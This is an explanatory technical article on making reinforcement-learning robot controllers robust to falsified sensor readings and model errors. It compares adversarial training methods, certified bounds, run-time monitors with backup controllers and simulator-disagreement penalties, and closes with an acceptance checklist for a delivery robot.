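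The adversarially trained Hopper policy had a return of 2,101 with correct readings but 3,156 with false readings from the critic-based attack. It therefore still had room to improve its return with correct readings, which suggests that these policies had not learned their tasks properly.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss in ordinary performance to the way the strongest attacker changes the search for a policy. Policy-gradient training makes small changes that raise the return, so it can stop at a mediocre policy if every nearby policy is worse. The attacker makes this more likely because it lowers the returns of fragile policies much more than those of robust ones. If the path from one robust policy to a better one passes through fragile policies, training cannot reach the better one.

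Suppose training can move only between neighbouring gaits in this table of invented returns:

| Gait | Undisturbed | Strongest attack | Milder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 39 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| C | 65 | 20 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 95 | 85 | 90 |

Gait E is the best in every column. Training that starts at A under the strongest attack stops at B, because moving to C would lower the return from 45 to 20. Under the milder attack, every step raises the return, so training reaches E. In a real task, ordinary training can also end at a fragile gait that is not on this path, because undisturbed returns don't show which gaits are fragile.

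Li and colleagues found the same kind of trap in a decision process with only two states and two actions. About a third of the starting policies led to a robust policy with a low return. Their result doesn't show how much of the loss on Ant or HalfCheetah the trap explains.

### A milder attacker

BARPO, Li and colleagues' method, uses the milder kind of attacker. Like the MAD attack, it looks for the false reading that changes the policy's action probabilities most, rather than the one that lowers the return most. The full version also adds the ordinary PPO objective to the training loss, an addition they call guidance.

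The table gives nominal return / worst attacked return. Approximate figures (≈) follow from percentages in the paper.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| Strongest attacker | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| Strongest attacker, guidance | 3699 / 1130 | 4206 / 2496 | 4997 / ≈1090 | ≈5390 / ≈1190 |
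| Milder attacker | ≈3680 / ≈1040 | ≈4270 / ≈3470 | ≈3610 / ≈3330 | ≈3640 / ≈2650 |
| Milder attacker, guidance (BARPO) | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

BARPO's nominal return is 4 percent below ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7 percent below on Ant, but higher on the other two tasks. Most of the loss under adversarial training therefore came from the training method rather than the task.

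The milder attacker alone still leaves nominal returns on HalfCheetah and Ant about 30 percent below those of ordinary PPO. Guidance restores nearly all of the nominal return on these tasks, even with the strongest attacker. The milder attacker mainly improves robustness. When guidance is also used, it nearly triples the lowest return under attack on HalfCheetah and more than doubles it on Ant. Li and colleagues' explanation based on poor stopping points fits these results, but mixing in the ordinary objective explains at least as much of the recovery in nominal return.

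Some trade-off remains on Walker2d. Adding guidance to the milder attacker raises the return without attack by about 460 but lowers the worst return under attack by about 770.

The theory behind the milder attacker is also incomplete. Li and colleagues prove that an attacker who lowers the return in small gradient steps does damage at least proportional to the change in the policy's action probabilities. They do not prove that the sensor reading that changes the actions most also does the most damage. For example, MAD, which looks for that reading, barely affected the ordinary Walker2d policy.

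BARPO's worst attacked returns come from only six attacks, and a search as large as that of Andam and colleagues might lower them.

### When robustness costs little or nothing

Zhang and colleagues found that training with the SA-Reg penalty noticeably improved undisturbed performance in several environments. Li and colleagues got similar results. In their tests, SA-Reg's undisturbed return was 14 percent higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper, 5 percent higher on Walker2d, practically equal on Ant and 5 percent lower on HalfCheetah. Its worst return under attack was also much higher on all four tasks. The gain on Hopper is smaller than the spread between episodes and comes from one selected policy per method, so it is weak evidence that the penalty improves undisturbed performance, though better evidence that the penalty need not do it much harm.

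Such results are consistent with Doyle's example. His controller is exactly optimal, so any change to it worsens its nominal performance. But a neural policy is rarely optimal, and training that makes it less sensitive may also correct some of its mistakes. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when no available policy improves both robustness and nominal performance.

Robustness can take little away from ordinary performance, even compared with an optimal controller. Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated the pitch and speed control of a Boeing 747 with a linear model. Under purely random noise, their robust controller performed about as well as the ordinary optimal controller. When the noise also had a slowly changing average, the robust controller performed best of the four they tested. The quadruped that Shi and colleagues retrained against an opponent also followed speed commands about as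 accurately as before.

### Does an ideal robust policy exist?

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that when an attacker falsifies sensor readings, the policy that performs best without an attack can fail, and there may be no single policy that is best from every state. So in some problems, no training method can remove the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

Li and several colleagues replied in 2024 with a restricted version of the problem, in which the attacker may report only false states that have the same optimal action as the true state. An ideal robust policy then exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. That policy loses nothing under attack because it chooses the correct action whichever permitted state the attacker reports.

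Both results are correct, because Zhang and colleagues don't restrict the attacker in this way. The two papers disagree about real tasks. Li and colleagues hold that optimality and robustness align in most practical tasks. That claim depends on whether realistic sensor errors leave the optimal action unchanged.

When a controller chooses between only a few actions, a small sensor error often leaves the best action unchanged. Suppose a robot can only push itself left or right, and should push against its lean. If its lean is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 and the reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the error can make the wrong push look best only when the true lean is within 0.05 of zero. In the other 90 percent of states, the reading still indicates the correct push.

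The assumption almost never holds exactly for a controller with continuous commands. In the linear-quadratic example, the optimal command for the leaning robot is −0.618 times the lean, so any error in the reading changes the command. A reading error of 0.05 changes it by only 0.031, and even an attacker who chooses such an error at every step raises the average cost by less than 0.2 percent. But an error of the same size could cause a fall near a ledge or just before a foot lands.

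How much return the wrong action costs is therefore a more useful question than whether the optimal action changes. A designer can estimate this from recorded states, using a well-trained policy and a critic Q for it:

loss = Q(s, action for the true reading) − Q(s, action for the false reading)

If the critic estimates that acting on any permitted false reading would lose little return in nearly every state, a robust policy should give up little nominal return. Large losses concentrated in a few states, such as landings, show where the policy needs protection or a better sensor. The estimate depends on the critic's accuracy and covers only one false reading at a time, so it can miss attacks that build up over many steps.

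The benchmark results suggest that whether a policy can be both robust and near-optimal depends on the machine. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues' RaC-SA policy kept nearly all of its return under attack and lost a moderate amount of return in normal conditions, so the two goals seem nearly compatible there. Hopper stayed fragile with every method they tested, and BARPO lost 64 percent of its return there in Li and colleagues' tests. These experiments can't show whether no policy is both fast and robust on Hopper at that attack budget or whether training has not yet found one.

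### When a robust policy is worth its cost

Suppose a share p of a machine's episodes occur under the strongest attack and the rest are undisturbed. Let N be the nominal return that the robust policy gives up and W the worst attacked return that it gains. It has the higher average return if p is above

N / (N + W)

On HalfCheetah, adversarial training lowers return by 5,048 − 1,412 = 3,636 without an attack and raises it by 1,079 + 213 = 1,292 under attack. The adversarially trained and ordinary policies therefore have equal average return when they are under attack 74 percent of the time (3,636 / 4,928). The break-even point is 73 percent for Walker2d, 52 percent for Hopper and 44 percent for Ant. Hardly any machine is attacked that often, so the ordinary policy almost always has the better average return.

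With BARPO, the break-even share is about 6 percent on both HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper and Walker2d, BARPO has the higher return with and without attacks, so it is better at any share. These figures assume that the worst returns reported under attack are the true worst returns.

Average return can greatly understate the cost of a failure. A robot that hits a person or destroys its own gearbox loses far more than the rest of an episode's reward. Suppose every attacked episode with the ordinary policy ends in an accident that the adversarially trained policy avoids, and the accident costs C in units of return. The break-even share becomes N / (N + W + C):

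| Cost of an accident | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 percent | 44 percent |
| 10,000 | 24 percent | 20 percent |
| 100,000 | 3.5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |

An accident with a penalty of 100,000 cancels the reward from about twenty ordinary HalfCheetah episodes. With that penalty, even the slow policy from adversarial training is better if more than about one episode in 29 is attacked. If it prevented only half of the accidents, it would be better on HalfCheetah only if more than 6.6 percent of episodes, or about one in 15, were attacked.

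If the robust policy caused one extra accident per 100 undisturbed episodes, its nominal cost would rise by 1,000 and the break-even share would rise from 3.5 to 4.4 percent. A designer should therefore measure how often each policy fails with and without disturbances, as well as its average return.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The designer first sets the test disturbances, using measurements of the machine, and then trains several policies with different amounts of robustness. Lee and colleagues did this for linear controllers by varying the opponent's budget from 0 to 0.1 in training and testing every controller at 0.1. The test budget must be the same for every policy, because if each were tested only at its own training budget, the one trained without an opponent would also be tested without one.

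Suppose five policies have these invented returns:

| Budget in training | Nominal | Worst case | Break-even share against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | – |
| 0.02 | 99 | 48 | 3 percent |
| 0.05 | 95 | 72 | 14 percent |
| 0.10 | 86 | 78 | 60 percent |
| 0.15 | 84 | 74 | Never better |

The last policy is worse than the fourth on both measures, so the designer can discard it. If about 10 percent of episodes are as bad as the worst case, the policy with a budget of 0.02 has the highest average return. At 30 percent, the best budget is 0.05.

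Often nobody can estimate that share. The designer can then set a minimum worst-case return and, among the policies that meet it, choose the one with the highest nominal return. With a minimum of 70, this is again the policy with a budget of 0.05. Raising the minimum to 75 would lower nominal return by another 9 points, and the designer can judge whether the extra protection justifies that loss. The chosen policy then needs to be tested again with new attackers and seeds.

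One network may cover the whole trade-off curve, which would save the time needed to train many policies. *Learning When to Act* describes a policy that balances stability against how often the controller sends commands, with a single weight in the reward setting the balance. The researchers trained separate policies for eleven weights, and also one policy that received the weight as an extra input, with a new weight drawn for every episode. The single policy came within 1 to 8 percent of the separate policies' results with two elevenths of the training steps.

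A designer could try the same approach with the weight on a robustness penalty, so that an operator could choose a more cautious setting for a wet floor without retraining. The published test concerned a different trade-off and used a single training seed, so it would be sensible to also train a few separate policies and check that the shared network matches them.

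## Worst-case bounds and run-time safeguards

The lowest return found in testing is only an upper estimate of the worst case. A certificate gives a proven lower limit on the return for every disturbance in a stated set, including untested ones. Such proofs cover only parts of a controller's behaviour or fairly small machines, so engineers also add safeguards that act while the machine is running.

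### Bounding one command

Consider a policy with a single neuron that reads a robot's lean x and its turning rate v and outputs a command u:

z = 2x + v − 0.1, with u = −1.5 × max(0, z)

Suppose the readings are 0.10 and 0.20, and may be wrong by up to 0.05 and 0.10. Without errors, z is 0.3 and the command is −0.45. The errors can move z by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, so z lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the command lies between −0.75 and −0.15. This calculation covers every permitted error, which no finite number of random trials can do.

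For a whole network, a program repeats the calculation layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer as the inputs to the next. The ranges soon become too wide because the calculation does not account for neurons sharing inputs. If two neurons both compute max(0, x + 1) and x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, each output lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

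Better methods express each neuron as a linear formula in the original readings, so that shared terms cancel. They have to approximate only the neurons whose z could fall on either side of zero. If z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the neuron's output lies between two parallel lines:

h/(h − l) × z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h/(h − l) × (z − l)

Exact bounds are too slow to compute on a running robot. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the linear method they build on is 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact computation on small networks and comes within 10 percent of the true bound. Public software such as auto_LiRPA, which Andam and colleagues used for their training penalties, now computes bounds of this kind.

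### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

CARRL, the method of Lütjens and colleagues, uses these bounds while the robot is running. It needs a critic Q(s, a) and a short list of actions. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the critic's value over every true state that could have produced the sensor reading, and it picks the action with the highest bound. Suppose the critic's value is 0.9 for going straight and 0.7 for swerving, but an obstacle may be closer than it appears. If the lower bounds are 0.2 for going straight and 0.6 for swerving, CARRL swerves. Each sensor can have its own error limit.

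In one test, CARRL steered a simulated robot that chose between 11 headings to avoid a pedestrian. A decision took about 20 milliseconds, mostly because the program computed the bounds for one action at a time. In another test, a controller balanced a pole on a cart. Noise of up to 0.25 in every reading lowered its score from 199 to 141, and adding CARRL with an assumed error of 0.05 raised it to 180. The noise could be five times the assumed error, so the proof did not apply and the gain is an ordinary test result.

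Even within the error limit, the proof covers only the critic's estimate of the return, not the actual return, so the bound is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. In the pedestrian task, when the assumed error was above about 0.1, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suspect that the bounds then included states that were rare in training, where the critic was inaccurate. CARRL also cannot handle continuous motor commands, an extension they left to future work.

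### From one action to a whole episode

A bound on one action does not bound the return, because a changed action leads the machine to a different state, where the attacker can choose again. If the attacker can force either of two actions at each step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible action sequences over 50 steps.

The return is safe if no permitted error can change any action, but this argument fails if even one action can change. Adding up the possible loss from every step gives the bound with the factor of 20,000, which is almost always uninformative.

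Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return without tracking individual actions. They add new normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of σ, to every reading before the policy receives it. A small falsification is then hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can change the probabilities of the possible outcomes only slightly. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

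√(sum of the squared changes to all readings at all steps) ≤ B

Suppose the smoothed policy reaches a given return with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches that return with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 95 percent, the guarantee is 87 percent for B = 0.5σ, 74 percent for B = σ and 36 percent for B = 2σ. The bound also holds against an attacker who adapts to what the policy has done so far and saves the budget for critical moments.

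Smoothing requires no knowledge of the network or the machine and adds very little computation at run time. The tester estimates p from many episodes and allows for sampling error. On the cart-pole task and the video game Pong, the proven average return was higher than the return of undefended policies under an actual attack.

The drawback is that small changes add up to a large budget over a long episode. An attacker who changes 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps uses a budget of 0.075 × √11,000 = 7.9. Guaranteeing even the 74 percent would require added noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, while the normalized readings have a standard deviation of 1. No policy could balance a robot with such readings, so smoothing is better suited to short episodes or brief attacks. It also offers no protection against changed dynamics, because p may be lower on a different machine.

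### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis begins with a set of possible starting states, computes a set that contains every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats this for each further step. If none of the sets contains a fallen state, the machine cannot fall during those steps. The calculation can include sensor errors, pushes and unknown masses, provided the engineer can give limits for them and has a model of the machine.

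In the toy model of a leaning robot, the command is −1.2 times the measured lean. Suppose the lean starts within ±0.1 and the reading may be wrong by up to 0.05. The next lean is −0.2 times the present one minus 1.2 times the error, so the bound on its size falls to 0.08, then 0.076, and approaches 0.075, which keeps the robot safe indefinitely. A cruder calculation that treats the lean and the command as independent gives bounds of 0.28, 0.68 and 1.55. These are too loose to rule out a fall, so a failure to prove safety is not evidence that the robot is in danger.

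Tracking the sets of reachable states precisely takes a great deal of computation for machines with many state variables. A grid with ten values per variable has a million cells for six variables, and 10³⁶ cells for the 36 positions and speeds of a legged robot with 12 joints. Methods that enclose the states in simple shapes need far less computation, but the shapes also include states the machine cannot reach, and this excess can build up from step to step.

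### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates are more general, but they still concern much smaller systems than a walking robot. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average return of smoothed policies when an attacker changes observations or actions. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to a score that also penalizes variation between episodes:

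score ≈ average return − (b/2) × variance of the return

With b = 0.05, a policy with an average return of 100 scores about 99 if the standard deviation is 5, but 90 if it is 20. Training policies to avoid risk generally raised their certified scores, but too much caution lowered them again. The experiments used small, standard benchmark tasks and a problem about when to replace a machine.

Researchers have extended stability certificates to somewhat larger machines. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, reward a policy for making the machine's path converge on a planned one. They tested simulated machines with up to 10 state variables, the largest a drone, and ran policies on three real robots, including one with six legs. Their proof applies to the best possible policy for that reward, which training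 may only approximate. The hardware runs therefore provide test evidence about those particular networks, not proof.

A statistical certificate is easier to obtain for a large machine because it requires only running the policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs 10,000 episodes for each of nine combinations of state and action errors, and widens its confidence bounds so that all nine hold simultaneously. A policy passes a condition if the upper bound on its failure rate is below 5 percent. A PPO policy reached its goal in every undisturbed episode but exceeded its safety budget in 10.6 percent of them, so it failed even without added errors. Such a certificate covers only errors generated as they were in the test, not a stronger attack within the same limits.

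### A monitor with a backup

Run-time assurance uses a monitor to check each command before the motors receive it. If the monitor predicts that the command would take the machine outside a safe region, it substitutes a command from a simple backup controller. This method doesn't require a proof about the neural network.

In *Learning When to Act*, the policy chooses a command and also how long to hold it. With q for the monitored angle, q′ for its rate of change, q″ for the acceleration that the model predicts and τ for the holding time, the monitor computes

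predicted angle = q + τq′ + ½τ²q″

If the monitored value exceeds a threshold, a backup controller takes over and holds its command for the shortest permitted time. The backup is a fixed linear rule, like an LQG controller without its Kalman filter. The threshold is low enough that the backup can correct the angle without exceeding the motor's limit.

For the linear models of a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the researchers proved that a backup command within the motor's limits never increases a weighted measure of the distance from balance. This does not guarantee that the angle stays below the threshold, because the angle can temporarily grow while the overall measure falls. The proof also does not cover the full nonlinear systems.

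The proof does not extend to the 12-state drone either. If the backup holds each command for the chosen minimum of 0.04 seconds, some errors grow by 19 percent per step in the linear model. The monitor never intervened in the drone's tests, including those with changed mass, so the tests did not show whether the backup could rescue the drone. The backup completed the nominal test when it flew the drone alone from ordinary starts, but its measure of roll speed was 38 times as high as the learned policy's.

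### When the monitor's model is wrong

The monitor also needs a model, and the same study tested the effect of a wrong mass in that model. The researchers raised or lowered each machine's mass by 30 percent but left the monitor and the backup unchanged. They compared the learned policy with a classical self-triggered controller, which holds each command for as long as its model predicts sufficient progress toward balance. The classical controller failed on the lightened pendulum and cart-pole, which moved faster than its model predicted.

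The learned policy with its monitor kept both machines stable. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the monitor intervened, over 100 episodes per condition.

| Machine | Mass in training | 30 percent lighter | Normal | 30 percent heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Normal | 30.48 | 0.00 | 4.99 |
| Pendulum | Random | 0.00 | 0.04 | 6.42 |
| Cart-pole | Normal | 13.91 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
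| Cart-pole | Random | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Planar drone | Normal | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Planar drone | Random | 1.23 | 1.03 | 0.88 |

Training with masses randomized from 60 to 140 percent of normal nearly eliminated interventions on the light pendulum and cart-pole, but slightly increased them on the drone and the heavy pendulum. It also let the light cart-pole's policy hold commands for 0.296 seconds on average, up from 0.201. All the tested masses were within that range, and the comparison used one training seed per method. A hundred episodes without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 percent.

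Randomized training improves the policy but does not correct errors in the monitor's model. Suppose the limit is 10 degrees, the angle is 6 degrees and growing by 15 degrees per second, and the policy's next command will be held for 0.2 seconds. If the model predicts an acceleration of 30 degrees per second squared, the predicted angle is 9.6 degrees and the monitor accepts the command. But on a lighter machine that accelerates twice as fast, the angle reaches 10.2 degrees, which is over the limit. An engineer can allow for this by lowering the monitor's threshold or having the monitor use the worst prediction over the measured range of masses.

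### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

A designer can also make the policy avoid situations where the simulator may be wrong. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that limit the expected total of unsafe events, such as collisions. Domain randomization averages this total over many simulators, and the average can be lower than the total on the real machine.

At every step, SPiDR passes the same state and action to several randomized simulators and measures how much their predicted next states differ:

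penalized cost = cost + λ × (sum of the variances of the predicted state variables)

If three simulators all predict a speed of 1.0, the penalty is zero. If they predict 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the variance is 0.16, and λ = 2 adds 0.32 to the cost. The policy has to keep the total penalized cost within the original budget, which discourages it from entering situations where the simulators disagree.

The safety guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the extra cost that the simulators' errors could cause on the real machine. Simulation alone cannot verify this condition, because simulators that share an error, such as omitting the motors' response time, may agree with one another and still be wrong. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget.

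In hardware tests, SPiDR kept the safety cost within its budget on both a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, while domain randomization greatly exceeded the budget despite meeting it in simulation. The tests used five trials per policy on the car and ten on the quadruped. SPiDR completed every quadruped trial without a fall, while RAMU, another robust safe method, succeeded in 12 percent. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

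SPiDR also drove the car better than domain randomization, because its slower policy did not overshoot the target. In three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators per step were enough to stay within the budget, and up to 32 added little training time. The method can still make a policy avoid high-reward situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### An acceptance checklist

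Before anyone uses a controller, its designer should write down which disturbances it has to withstand, what evidence supports each claim and when the machine must stop. This example is for a hypothetical four-legged delivery robot.

| Disturbance | Accepted range | Evidence | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-sensor offset | Up to 1 degree | Search for the worst offsets, then 299 new episodes without a fall | A check in a known pose finds a larger offset |
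| Delay | Up to 40 ms | Sweep to 80 ms, with jitter and gaps | The latest reading is more than 40 ms old |
| Payload | Up to 5 kg | Grid of weight, position and friction, then loaded walks | The loading scale shows more than 5 kg |
| Push | Up to 100 N for 0.1 s | Several trained opponents, then hardware pushes in eight directions | The robot falls |
| Falsified readings | Not covered | None | Software detects tampering |

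Without the last row, an operator might assume that tests with random noise also cover an attack. If a row relies on a proof, the designer should also list the proof's assumptions, such as the model of the machine and the largest sensor error.

The backup needs its own tests because it takes over when the robot is already in trouble. The tester can record the states in which the monitor intervenes, start the backup from those states, and add the same delays, loads and slippery floors. Cutting the power is not a safe backup for a walking robot because the robot would collapse. It may need to take several steps before it can sit down, so the monitor has to intervene early enough to allow them. The tester should also give the monitor a wrong value for the mass and count the dangerous commands it accepts.

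A rising intervention rate can reveal a change in the machine before the machine fails, as it did with the light cart-pole. In another test, a constant torque equal to a quarter of the motor's limit raised the pendulum's rate to 89 percent, so the backup was in control most of the time. The designer should set a limit on this rate in advance. However, the rate will not reveal every problem. The planar drone's rate stayed near 1 percent when its thrust was disturbed, because the monitor tracked tilt and the disturbance affected height.

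The acceptance should also expire when the robot changes. After a new motor, a software update or further training, the robot should stay out of use until someone has repeated the tests whose results the change could affect.
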